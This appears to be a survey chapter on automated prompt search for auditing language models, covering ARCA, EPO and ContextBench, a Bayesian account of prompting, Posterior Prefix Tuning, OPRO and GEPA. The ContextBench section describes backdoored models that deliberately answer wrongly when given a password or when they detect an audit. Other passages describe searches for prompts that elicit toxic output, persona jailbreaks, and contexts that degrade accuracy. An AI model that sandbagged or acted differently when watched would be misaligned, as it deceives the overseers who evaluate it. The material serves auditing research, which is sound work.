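An evaluator may know what kind of behaviour to look for without knowing which output would show it. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, therefore search for a prompt z and an output y together. A score φ(z, y) measures how well the pair shows the behaviour, such as a French prompt with an English continuation, and y must be the model's greedy output for z. Because greedy decoding has no useful gradient, their algorithm, ARCA (autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent), maximises

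φ(z, y) + β log p(y | z),

where β sets the weight of the likelihood term. If p(y | z) is above 0.5, every token of y must also have a probability above 0.5, so greedy decoding is certain to produce y. In practice it often does so at much lower probabilities. The program returns a pair only if the model's actual greedy output is y and φ exceeds a threshold, so every returned pair is a real instance of the behaviour as φ defines it. If it finds no such pair within a set number of iterations, it reports failure.

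If y can vary, the evaluator doesn't have to guess a target text. But the likelihood term still measures the probability of only one output at a time, so prompt A would score higher on it than prompt B in the earlier comparison. This matters less when auditing greedy decoding, where each prompt has only one output.

ARCA updates one token at a time, first in the prompt and then in the output. Output tokens need special treatment because each one affects the likelihood in two ways. The model has to predict it from the earlier tokens, and it is also part of the context for the later ones. The gradient with respect to its embedding captures only the second effect, and for the last token it is zero. Jones and colleagues therefore split the likelihood of an output with candidate token v at position i:

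log p(y | z) = log p(y₁…yᵢ₋₁, v | z) + log p(yᵢ₊₁…yₙ | z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁, v).

One forward pass gives the first term exactly for every v in the vocabulary. ARCA approximates the second term linearly, using the average of gradients taken at 32 random tokens instead of the gradient at the current token. It then computes the exact objective for the 32 best candidates and keeps the candidate with the highest value.

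In one test, the target outputs were the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022, and the prompt could not contain the name. ARCA found a prompt for GPT-2 in 72% of runs and AutoPrompt in 58%. When prompts could contain only lowercase tokens, ARCA succeeded in 55% of runs and AutoPrompt in 30%. Because the output was fixed, the two methods differed only in how they computed the linear prediction. Better predictions therefore improve the result even when an exact check follows, because the check covers only the shortlisted candidates.

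GBDA, the third method in the comparison, never succeeded in more than 5% of runs. It learns a probability for each token at each position, optimises the expected objective under those probabilities, and converts them to text only at the end. Its low success rate is consistent with the other evidence on late conversion, though GBDA differs from ARCA in other ways too.

ARCA and AutoPrompt differed more when the output was free to vary. ARCA found French and German prompts with English continuations, and harmless-looking prompts with toxic continuations, while AutoPrompt found neither. Jones and colleagues attribute this difference to ARCA's exact term for output tokens.

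Some of these successes score well on φ without fully showing the behaviour it was meant to measure. Jones and colleagues scored language by adding up scores for single tokens, so "faire affluent lieu versdu" counted as French although it is not a sentence. They chose a similar word-by-word score for toxicity because, when they used a neural classifier, the search found outputs that the classifier wrongly labelled toxic.

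### Fluency penalties

Unrestricted token searches tend to return gibberish. Many methods discourage this with a penalty based on the prompt's cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Predictable text has low cross-entropy. Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy, so a cross-entropy of 5 is a perplexity of about 148.

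If f(z) is the score that the search would otherwise maximise, the penalised objective is

f(z) − λ × cross-entropy(z).

This is a different objective from f, and its best prompt depends on λ. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched for prompts that would make Pythia-12B continue with "dog", without using the word itself. Their f was the model's raw score (logit) for "dog" minus its highest score for any other token. They list seven prompts, from the most fluent to the highest-scoring. Applying the formula to those seven shows how the weight moves the choice:

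| λ | Chosen prompt | Logit difference | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | canine reading Bh triv … The | 4.62 | 18,840 |
| 0.5 | canine not running and shown by 1. >The | 3.59 | 341 |
| 1 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 208 |
| 4 | animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your | 1.13 | 94 |
| 20 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 72 |

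With λ = 20, the logit difference is negative, so the chosen prompt no longer makes "dog" the most likely next token. How much the penalty reduces the utility U depends on how U is defined. If U is 1 whenever "dog" is the most likely token, the penalty doesn't reduce U until λ reaches about 10.9, because every prompt chosen at a lower λ makes "dog" the most likely token. If U always increases with the logit difference, any λ above about 0.05 reduces U.

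The right weight λ is hard to know in advance, so Thompson and colleagues search with several values at once. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), keeps one prompt for each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10. In each iteration, EPO uses gradients to shortlist token replacements and creates 32 variants of every prompt, 256 in total. It then computes the exact score and cross-entropy of each variant and, for every λ, keeps the one with the best penalised score. The result approximates a Pareto frontier, a set of prompts in which no prompt is both more fluent and higher-scoring than another. GCG is the special case with one prompt and λ = 0.

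EPO still gets stuck, so every 30 iterations the program discards all but one prompt and rebuilds the population. Even with these restarts, 60 runs on the same neuron from different random starting prompts reached maximum activations between 2.4 and 10.2. A single run can therefore fall far short of the highest activation the search could find.

A penalty is an awkward way to require fluent prompts, because it keeps trading score for fluency even after the prompt is fluent enough. Cardoso and colleagues let the user set a threshold and penalise only the cross-entropy above it. They also raise the penalty weight λ gradually during the search, so that early iterations can pass through less fluent text.

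### ContextBench

Graham and colleagues presented ContextBench at the ICLR 2026 conference as a test of whether searches can find prompts that are both effective and fluent. It has 715 tasks in three families:

| Family | Tasks | What EPO maximises, apart from fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 205 | Activation of one chosen feature |
| Stories | 500 | Logit of a wanted next word minus that of the original |
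| Backdoored models | 10 | Logits of tokens that show the hidden behaviour |

The internal features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many components, each ideally corresponding to one concept. The story tasks, which include the earlier hiker and healthcare examples, use 100 handwritten stories with five wanted words each.

Graham and colleagues also extended EPO to make larger changes than single-token replacements allow. EPO-Assist shows the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 iterations and adds its suggestions to the population. EPO-Inpainting works on the feature tasks, where the program can measure each token's contribution. Every 15 iterations, it keeps the 25% of tokens that activate the feature most and a random selection of the others, and another language model, LLaDA, fills in the rest. In both versions, the gradient search then continues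 from the new text.

To compare methods at similar fluency, Graham and colleagues counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes repetitive text, which is very predictable but not fluent. Within this range, negative cross-entropy had a rank correlation of 0.94 with human fluency ratings on 80 examples.

Across 102 of the feature tasks, EPO beat prompts written by GPT-4o on 97%, and EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% and lost on 37%. Few of GCG's prompts were fluent enough to count. Even when fluency was ignored, GCG activated the features less strongly than EPO, which is surprising because GCG optimised only activation. GCG averaged 2.2 times the strongest activation in a text corpus, compared with 3.3 times for EPO. This is probably because EPO explores from eight prompts at once and GCG from only one. If so, GCG's poorer search reduced activation more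 than EPO's fluency penalty did.

The stories gave the opposite result. GPT-4o, whose instructions named the wanted word, beat EPO on 87.5% of them and EPO-Assist on 83.3%. The searches also sometimes took the shortcut of inserting the wanted word itself. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO and GCG each did this in eight, and EPO-Assist did it in two. Filtering the candidates can prevent this.

Backdoored models behave normally unless the prompt contains a trigger, and the task is to recover that trigger from the behaviour alone. In one group of models, a password makes the model deliberately answer science questions wrongly. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, but neither recovered a password of two or three tokens. Exact evaluation does not help with these longer passwords, because a prompt with only part of the password scores no better than one with none of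 it. Some of the prompts that EPO found raised the surrogate objective without revealing the backdoor, because they made the model answer wrongly in other ways, such as by adding a second question or asking for the alphabet.

Changing the surrogate made a much larger difference in another model, which answers wrongly when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. When EPO maximised the logits of wrong answers, it never produced a prompt resembling the trigger. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, to detect the trigger and used the probe's direction as the target. The resulting prompts were much closer to the trigger and made the model answer wrongly nearly 100% of the time. Training the probe required labelled examples of the trigger, which an evaluator looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

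## A Bayesian model in which the gap can be calculated

We can't measure the regret of a prompt search in a large language model because nobody knows the best prompt. In small transformers trained on coin flips and similar sequences, a formula gives the expected utility of every prompt, so the regret can be calculated. One search method designed for these transformers maximises a surrogate that also has a formula, which lets us calculate the gap between the surrogate and the expected utility.

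### A posterior over latent tasks

On the latent posterior model, a transformer's context is evidence about the hidden process that produced the text, and the transformer predicts by averaging over the processes that might have done so. Each possible process is a latent task. Write P(k) for the prior probability of task k, and k(y | x) for the probability that task k continues the text x with token y. The transformer's prediction is then

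p(y | x) = Σₖ P(k | x) · k(y | x), where P(k | x) ∝ P(k) · P(x | k).

Suppose each sequence comes from flipping a coin with its own probability p of giving a one. The prior for p is Beta(½, ½), which favours values near 0 and 1. After n flips with h ones, the predicted probability of a one on the next flip is (h + ½)/(n + 1). This is 0.5 before any flips and falls to 0.0098 after 50 zeros.

Ordinary next-token training produces this behaviour if every training sequence comes from a freshly drawn task. As Genewein and colleagues explain, this is because the network's average log-loss exceeds the Bayesian predictor's by exactly the KL divergence between their distributions over sequences, which is zero only when the distributions are identical. With enough data, capacity and optimisation, the network therefore approaches the Bayesian predictor. Baker and colleagues call networks trained this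 way Bayes-filtered transformers.

The approximation is good in small cases. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer trained on a mixture of regression tasks came within 0.01 of the exact Bayesian predictor on 1,000 test prompts. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) starts from the same result to explain what large models learn from next-token prediction. The approximation is much less certain to hold for large models, because their latent tasks are unknown and their training may stop far from the optimum. Baker and colleagues expect the Bayesian model to describe real-world transformers "at best loosely".

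If the model holds, the elicitation objective becomes

J(z) = Σₖ P(k | z) · μ(k; z),

where μ(k; z) is the expected utility of the continuations that task k would produce after prompt z. A good prompt puts most of the posterior on tasks with high utility. Baker and colleagues interpret jailbreaks that assign the model a persona in this way, as prompts that move the posterior towards characters who would produce the harmful output.

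### Which targets a prompt can reach

Genewein and colleagues prove that a prompt can make a Bayesian predictor as good on a target as a predictor built for that target, if the target is a single task to which the prior gives some weight. A long enough hard prompt concentrates the posterior on that task. The prompt may have to be very long, though. If the prior over coins is uniform and the target coin lands heads 20% of the time, a prompt of 100 flips with 20 heads leaves the posterior for the coin's bias with a standard deviation of 0.040. With 1,000 flips and 200 heads, it is still 0.013.

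The guarantee fails for many mixtures of tasks, even when the prior covers every task in the mixture. One example is the equal mixture of a 20% coin and an 80% coin that soft prefixes failed to match in the earlier experiments. Ideal prediction requires a posterior with two peaks. With a uniform prior, any sequence of flips gives a posterior with only one, because the prior and the likelihood are both log-concave (their logarithms never curve upwards) and so is their product. A balanced prompt puts the peak at 0.5, which is not the probability of heads for either coin. With no prompt, the network predicts well at first but wrongly after long runs. After ten heads it predicts another head with probability 0.92, when the correct probability for this mixture is 0.80.

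A prompt also can't make the network perform a substantially new task. For example, a network that has learned only about coins can't predict a source that strictly alternates heads and tails, because it ignores the order of the flips and predicts about 0.5 however long the alternation has gone on. A coin bias that never came up in training doesn't count as new, since a uniform prior covers it. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what counts as new for a frontier model, because nobody can write down its training distribution.

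The mixture limit matters less in much safety testing, because an evaluator who wants one behaviour as often as possible can put the whole posterior on a single task.

### Why the best prompt can look wrong

Even when an optimal prompt exists, it may not resemble the target. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) searched every binary prompt up to a given length, for both ideal Bayesian predictors and trained networks. In one case, the training data came from two equally common coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%, and the target was the 70% coin.

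The best prompt is all heads, although the natural prompt is a sequence with about 70% heads. Heads are 3.5 times as likely from the 70% coin as from the 20% coin, so each head is evidence for the target and each tail is evidence against it. With five flips, the posterior probability of the target coin is 86% after three heads and two tails, 98% after four heads and one tail, and 99.8% after five heads. But the 70% coin produces five heads in a row only 17% of the time, and ten in a row only 3%. Someone who saw the optimised prompt without knowing about the 20% coin would probably guess that the target always lands heads.

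If the target is instead a 60% coin, which never occurs in training, we can learn almost nothing from the proportion of heads in the best prompt. To predict a 60% chance of heads on the next flip, the network needs a posterior of 80% on the 70% coin, since 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. By Wenliang and colleagues' formula, the prompt of at most ten flips that comes closest has five heads and five tails, and it gives a prediction of 0.598. As the network has to predict more flips, the length of the best prompt varies with no obvious pattern, and eventually the best prompt is all heads again. Wenliang and colleagues suggest that reports of short prompts working best may be partly due to poor searches among long ones.

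The best prompt is also hard to identify from data. Many prompts have almost the same loss, so the prompt the search returns depends on which target sequences are sampled. In the two-coin case, more data did not always make the search more likely to return the true best prompt, even with an ideal predictor. With a uniform prior over biases, the best prompt roughly matched the target's proportion of heads when prompts and continuations were long, and larger samples identified the best prompt more reliably.

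Expert demonstrations made poor prompts in a more complicated test. Wenliang and colleagues trained networks to imitate players of varying skill who chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each prompt showed the network eight plays, and the network then played 300 rounds on new machines. Prompts taken from the most skilled players led to lower returns than the best prompts, which showed very little exploration and mostly plays of the better machine. The expert prompts also did worse than a handwritten prompt that showed no exploration. Even when a search over all prompts estimated each prompt's return from 100,000 games, it picked an optimal prompt only about 80% of the time.

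Wenliang and colleagues found similar patterns in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Gemma-3 on film reviews and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write many prompts meant to elicit positive or negative reviews. The prompt with the lowest loss did not always express the intended sentiment. With 250 reviews, the search rarely identified the best prompt in the list, and it needed about 1,700 to identify it half the time. These findings agree with the coin results, but they don't test the Bayesian explanation, because the prior over reviews is unknown.

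*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) attributes unintelligible prompts to an ill-posed search problem, and instead samples from a posterior over prompts, which favours readable ones. This explanation is compatible with the one based on the training distribution. If many prompts have nearly the same loss, preferring readable text has little effect on the score. But when the best prompt is strange because of the training distribution, as in the two-coin case, requiring a natural prompt does lower the score.

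### Posterior Prefix Tuning

If a transformer really holds a posterior over tasks, we can search in the space of tasks and run the network very little. Baker and colleagues built a method on this idea, Posterior Prefix Tuning (PPT). For the coin network it works as follows:

1. Let the network generate 5,000 sequences of 2,000 tokens with no prompt. The proportion of ones in each sequence is approximately one draw of p from the prior that the network has learned.
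2. Replace the hard prompt by a single number α, the probability that each of its m tokens is a one.
3. Give every sampled p a weight, W, equal to the average probability that a coin of bias p produces a prompt drawn in this way.
4. Average the utility over the samples with these weights, and change α to increase the average.
5. Convert the final α into a hard prompt.

Each token of the drawn prompt is a one with probability α, and the coin then matches it with probability p. It is a zero with probability 1 − α, and the coin matches it with probability 1 − p. The weight, which Baker and colleagues call the tilt factor, is therefore

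W(p; α) = [αp + (1 − α)(1 − p)]ᵐ.

Multiplying the prior by W and rescaling gives the tilted posterior. The surrogate objective J_tilt(α) is the average of μ(p) under this posterior, where μ(p) is the expected utility of continuations from a coin of bias p.

Because J_tilt is a ratio of two weighted sums, the quotient rule turns its derivative into a covariance:

dJ_tilt/dα = Cov(μ(p), d log W/dα),

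taken under the tilted posterior. If raising α increases the weight of the samples with high utility, the covariance is positive and the method raises α. The calculation uses only the stored samples, so it needs no further run of the network and no backpropagation. The same samples also serve for any other utility.

The sampling itself takes 10 million forward passes. A coordinate search in the same experiments takes at most about 82,000, so PPT uses less computation only when an evaluator has more than about 120 searches of that length to run. However, sampling doesn't require access to the network's weights.

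The first version computes μ(p) from a formula. The second estimates it from one sampled continuation per p. The estimate is noisier, but sampling is the only option when the utility has no formula, as with a judge's score.

To obtain a hard prompt from α, the program compares J_tilt at the two whole numbers of ones nearest to mα and keeps whichever scores better. The order of the ones doesn't affect an ideal coin predictor's predictions. The comparison still uses J_tilt, so it can't correct an error in the surrogate.

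Baker and colleagues also trained a second network on what they call a reinforced urn. Each sequence has two hidden probabilities, one for the token that follows a zero and one for the token that follows a one. PPT optimises a table of transition probabilities and a distribution for the first token. To snap, it builds a sequence whose transition counts match the table as closely as possible.

If the prompt distribution always produces the same prompt, W is the likelihood of that prompt, and J_tilt equals J. The surrogate can therefore be wrong only when the prompt distribution is random.

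### Mixed results against coordinate search

Baker and colleagues ran every method with ten random seeds on both networks, using prompts of 6 and 50 tokens and four-token continuations. They used three utilities. Two are the balanced-brackets and reverse cross-entropy utilities described earlier, and the third is the negative squared difference between the proportion of ones in the continuation and a target frequency.

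The comparison method, greedy coordinate search, here ranked candidates by J itself, so its failures come from getting stuck in local optima and not from a surrogate gap. PPT can move freely between prompts, but it maximises a surrogate instead of J.

The table gives mean values of J for a selection of the tests, where higher is better:

| Network and utility | Prompt length | Coordinate search | PPT with exact μ | PPT with sampled μ |
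|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, reverse cross-entropy (10% ones) | 50 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −1.23 |
| Coin, target frequency 0.2 | 50 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Coin, balanced brackets | 50 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Urn, reverse cross-entropy (90% repeats) | 6 | −2.19 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| Urn, reverse cross-entropy (90% repeats) | 50 | −1.72 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| Urn, balanced brackets | 6 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
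| Urn, balanced brackets | 50 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

PPT did best on the urn with reverse cross-entropy. Baker and colleagues tried 19 targets, nine of them symmetric and ten with random transition tables. PPT with exact μ had a higher mean than coordinate search on all 19 targets at length 6 and on 17 at length 50. There are only 64 possible prompts of length 6, so they could also rank each returned prompt among all of them. PPT usually returned one of the best three, while coordinate search had an average rank between about 5 and 16.

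Neither PPT nor coordinate search was consistently better on the frequency utility. On the urn, PPT did much better at length 6 when the target frequency was near 0 or 1, and the two methods were roughly level at length 50. On the coin at length 50, coordinate search did better at every target frequency.

PPT's worst result was on balanced brackets with the urn at length 50, where its versions averaged between 0.014 and 0.021 and coordinate search averaged 0.61. Baker and colleagues point to the effective sample size, which is low when a few samples carry most of the weight, making the gradient estimate unreliable. As a share of the 5,000 samples, it fell from about 0.2 at length 6 to about 0.07 at length 50. They did not isolate the cause of the failure, and a low effective sample size cannot explain it on its own. The share was even lower, about 0.03, for the urn target that alternates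 90% of the time, yet PPT still beat coordinate search there, scoring −0.61 against −1.48.

A simple error in the surrogate doesn't explain the failure either. An obvious prompt is () and so on, up to 50 tokens. For an ideal predictor, J is 0.93 at this prompt, and J_tilt is the same because there is only one prompt to average over. Unless J_tilt is even higher for some other table, the search or the snapping must have missed a prompt that the surrogate scores correctly. Coordinate search also fell well short of 0.93.

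I suspect PPT often returned prompts ending in the wrong bracket. If the same alternation starts with a closing bracket, it ends with an opening one. The network then predicts a closing bracket, which cannot begin a balanced string, and J drops to 0.017. This explanation roughly fits the published averages. At length 6 the two alternating prompts score 0.58 and 0.07. If nine runs found the better prompt and one found the other, their average would be 0.53, close to the 0.54 published for PPT with sampled μ.

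The longer length would make this mistake harder to avoid. If the table alternates 90% of the time, the influence of the first bracket on the last is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. A third remains after five steps, but only 0.00002 after 49, so J_tilt barely depends on which bracket comes first. The effective sample size suggests that the final tables were still random, since a strict alternation of 50 tokens would give about 0.03 instead of 0.07. Looking at the returned prompts would settle the question, but the published tables contain only average scores.

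### The gap for coin flips

For the coin network, we can work out exactly why PPT loses at a target frequency of 0.2. The following calculation, which Baker and colleagues do not report, applies the formulas to an ideal predictor with 50-token prompts.

A continuation of four flips from a coin of bias p has an expected squared error equal to its variance, p(1 − p)/4, plus the squared difference (p − 0.2)². Therefore

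μ(p) = −(0.04 − 0.15p + 0.75p²).

This is highest at p = 0.1 rather than 0.2, because a more biased coin gives less variable results.

A real prompt with h ones has likelihood pʰ(1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ʰ, which peaks at p = h/50. The posterior is Beta(h + ½, 50 − h + ½), so p has mean (h + ½)/51 and mean square (h + ½)(h + 1½)/(51 × 52). Substituting these two values into μ gives J for every h. The best prompt has four ones, with J = −0.034.

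The tilt factor has a different shape. Writing it as [(1 − α) + (2α − 1)p]⁵⁰ shows that it decreases steadily in p when α is below ½ and increases steadily when α is above ½. It never peaks in between. At α = 0.2, a real prompt with 10 ones gives p a posterior mean of 0.206, but the tilted posterior has a mean of 0.013. The surrogate matches the true objective at α = 0 and α = 1, where the prompt is all zeros or all ones, and can be far from it elsewhere:

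| α | Ones in the matching prompt | J_tilt | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.0387 | −0.0387 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −0.0386 | −0.0339 |
| 0.2 | 10 | −0.0384 | −0.0433 |
| 0.3 | 15 | −0.0381 | −0.0667 |
| 0.4 | 20 | −0.0375 | −0.1044 |
| 0.5 | 25 | −0.2463 | −0.1561 |

J_tilt peaks at α = 0.41 with a value of −0.0375. This corresponds to 20.6 ones, so the program must choose between 20 and 21. Their surrogate scores differ by only about 0.00001, in favour of 21. J is −0.104 with 20 ones and −0.114 with 21, so the regret is 0.07 or 0.08. Returning 50 zeros would have given a regret of only 0.005.

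We can see where the error comes from by changing the order of the averages in J_tilt. For the coin network this gives

J_tilt(α) = Σ_z κ(z) p(z) J(z) / Σ_z κ(z) p(z),

where κ(z) is the probability of drawing prompt z when each token is a one with probability α, and p(z) is the probability that the network itself generates z when it has no prompt. J_tilt is therefore an average of true utilities, but one that greatly favours prompts the network would produce anyway. With this prior, the network produces 50 zeros about 8% of the time, while any particular sequence with 20 ones has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. A prompt drawn at α = 0.4 has 20 ones on average. Yet 57% of the weight in J_tilt goes to the all-zeros prompt, and the weighted average number of ones is about one.

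The optimiser is therefore choosing a weighting over prompts with very few ones. Raising α towards 0.41 increases J_tilt because it moves some weight from prompts with no ones to prompts with between one and four, which is a real improvement. The snapping step then introduces the error by treating α as the proportion of ones in the prompt and returning a prompt with 20 ones.

These figures are consistent with the published averages. Coordinate search averaged −0.03, near the true optimum of −0.034. PPT averaged −0.07, better than the −0.104 or −0.114 we would expect if every run had reached the surrogate's peak. Between α = 0 and α = 0.45, J_tilt varies by only 0.0013, so runs can stop at very different values of α. The program stops when J_tilt has not improved by more than 0.00001 for 100 steps. Around α = 0.15, a gain of that size requires α to move by about 0.005, so a run that takes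 small steps may stop well before the peak.

The effective sample sizes, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.21 across the ten seeds, support this explanation. For an ideal predictor, α = 0.1 gives 0.12 and α = 0.41 gives 0.21, so the runs probably ended at α values throughout that range. A run that stopped near α = 0.1 would return about five ones and score −0.034, close to the optimum. A better optimiser would therefore have made the average result worse. Errors in the sampled prior did not cause this result, because PPT also averaged −0.07 when Baker and colleagues drew its samples from the exact prior.

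The same surrogate works when the best prompt is an extreme one. With reverse cross-entropy and a target of 10% ones, μ(p) = 4(log 0.9 − p log 9), which falls as p rises. Because the other term in the covariance, d log W/dα, always rises with p, the covariance is negative at every α and J_tilt is highest at α = 0. The true objective is also highest for the all-zeros prompt, where the two objectives are equal. The same argument applies to any utility for which μ(p) is monotonic in p.

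A large gap can also be harmless. For balanced brackets on the coin network, J_tilt peaks at α = ½, where W is the same for every p and the tilted posterior is just the prior. The surrogate is then far too low, but the snapped prompt, with 25 ones, is a true optimum:

| Utility on the coin network | α at the surrogate's peak | J_tilt at the peak | J after snapping | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
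| Reverse cross-entropy, 10% ones | 0 | −0.508 | −0.508 | 0 |
| Balanced brackets | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.120 | 0 |
| Target frequency 0.2 | 0.41 | −0.037 | −0.114 | 0.080 |

Transfer for reverse cross-entropy still depends on an accurate search. At α = 0.1, J_tilt is −0.519, which is 0.011 below its peak, but the matching prompt with five ones has a J of −1.37, for a regret of 0.86. PPT with exact μ reached the optimum in these tests. PPT with sampled μ reached an average J of −1.23, about the J of a prompt with four ones, so the noise in its gradient probably kept it slightly away from α = 0.

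## Prompts rewritten by a language model from sampled scores

Developers often use a language model through a service that returns text but no gradients, and sometimes no token probabilities. They can still search for a prompt by having a second language model, the proposer, write candidates and then testing each one on examples.

### The rewriting loop

Most methods of this kind are versions of one algorithm:

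1. Put a starting prompt in a pool.
2. Choose a prompt z from the pool, run the model with it on some examples, and score each output with U.
3. Show the proposer a record of those runs and ask for a new prompt, z′.
4. Run the model with z′ on some examples, score each output with U, and compute the average, Ĵ(z′).
5. Add z′ to the pool if Ĵ(z′) is high enough, and otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest Ĵ.

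The true utility enters in steps 2 and 4, provided that a program can check outputs exactly, as it can with the answer to a maths problem. The true objective J never enters. Steps 5 and 6 use a sample average in its place:

Ĵ(z) = (1/KM) Σₖ Σₘ U(yₖₘ),

where the model produces M outputs for each of K examples. For a prompt that we choose before drawing the examples, the expected value of Ĵ is exactly J. This surrogate therefore has no built-in preference for one form of the behaviour, unlike the likelihood of a single target text. Its errors come from sampling, although the highest of many noisy averages is usually an overestimate, so the final prompt needs a test on a held-out set.

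The proposer affects only which prompts the program tests. A poor suggestion usually wastes some runs and does no other harm.

### OPRO

Yang, Wang and colleagues introduced OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2024). At each step, OPRO gives its proposer the 20 best instructions so far, sorted by ascending score and shown with their scores, along with three solved example questions. The proposer then writes eight new instructions. OPRO doesn't show it the studied model's responses to the earlier instructions.

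On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the program scored each instruction on 3.5% of the training questions, or about 260. If an instruction's true accuracy is 80%, its accuracy on 260 random questions has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so the order of the top 20 instructions is partly luck. The program also took one greedy output per question, so the search maximised accuracy under greedy decoding, which can differ from accuracy when the model samples its answers.

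The model PaLM 2-L solved 34.0% of the test questions with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step." The best instruction from the search, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", reached 80.2%. A longer version of the same advice, from earlier work on automatic prompt generation, reached 58.8%. Accuracy depends so heavily on wording that a proposer can't reliably predict it, so the search must test each candidate.

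Language models are not good optimisers in general, even when given a list of past attempts with scores. Yang and colleagues tried the same format on the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. GPT-4 found the best route in all five problems with 10 cities but in none with 50, where its routes were on average 11% longer than the best route. OPRO probably works better on prompts because the proposer has already learned a lot about how people write instructions.

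### GEPA

A score leaves out most of the information in a run. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer the full transcripts and written feedback on each output along with the scores. The feedback might be a compiler's error message, a list of failed requirements or a person's explanation of a grade.

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) can optimise systems with several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and another for answering from the results. It first divides the training examples into a feedback set and a selection set. Each iteration then has five steps:

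1. Choose a candidate from the pool, and choose one of its prompts in rotation.
2. Run the system on a small batch from the feedback set, collecting transcripts, scores and written feedback.
3. Have the proposer read this material and rewrite the chosen prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same batch, and discard it unless the average score rises.
5. If it survives, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

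When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection set. It estimates J with little compute for every proposal, then more accurately for those that pass the first estimate.

The "Pareto" in the name refers to how GEPA chooses which candidate to rewrite. It considers only candidates with the best score on at least one example in the selection set, and removes any that another candidate dominates. It then picks one at random, in proportion to the number of examples on which each is best. Suppose the pool has three candidates:

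| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.725 |

GEPA rewrites A with probability ¾ and B with probability ¼. It never rewrites C, which is best on no example, but it would return C if the search stopped here because C has the highest average. This conflict can't arise when scores are only 0 or 1, because the candidate with the highest average then ties for best on every example it solves. The rule keeps a candidate like B available because B may contain an instruction that A lacks.

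On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule raised scores by an average of 12.4 points. Always rewriting the candidate with the highest average score raised them by 6.1 points with the same feedback. About half of GEPA's gain on these tasks therefore depended on how it chose candidates.

### GEPA's results and later tests

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In this comparison it trained the model's weights and left the prompts alone. It had 24,000 runs per task. The scores are for Qwen3 8B:

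| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
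| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks and by 6 points on average. The exception, AIME-2025, has only 30 problems, so GRPO's 6-point lead there amounts to less than two problems. Agrawal and colleagues say that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer runs. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs, but nobody would have known then that it was the best. By total budget, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer runs.

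With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2. TextGrad, which also rewrites prompts from written criticism, reached 59.1. MIPROv2, which searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples, reached 58.7.

Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to search for bad contexts, by rewarding wrong answers while requiring the prompt to state the task correctly. The search added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder text from the format instruction instead of an answer. Since the utility counted wrong answers of any kind, the drop is weak evidence about whether trivia harms the model's mathematics.

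Later tests found gains on some tasks and none on others. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two recent reasoning models. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek gain came mainly from more final answers being complete and in the required format. On HotpotQA, GEPA improved neither model, and for Qwen it returned the starting prompt unchanged.

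GEPA made its largest gain in the original tests on HotpotQA, but the two studies share little beyond the questions. Agrawal and colleagues optimised a system that had to search for documents, and GEPA wrote detailed instructions for its search queries. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs, including the two it needed, which probably left much less for an instruction to improve.

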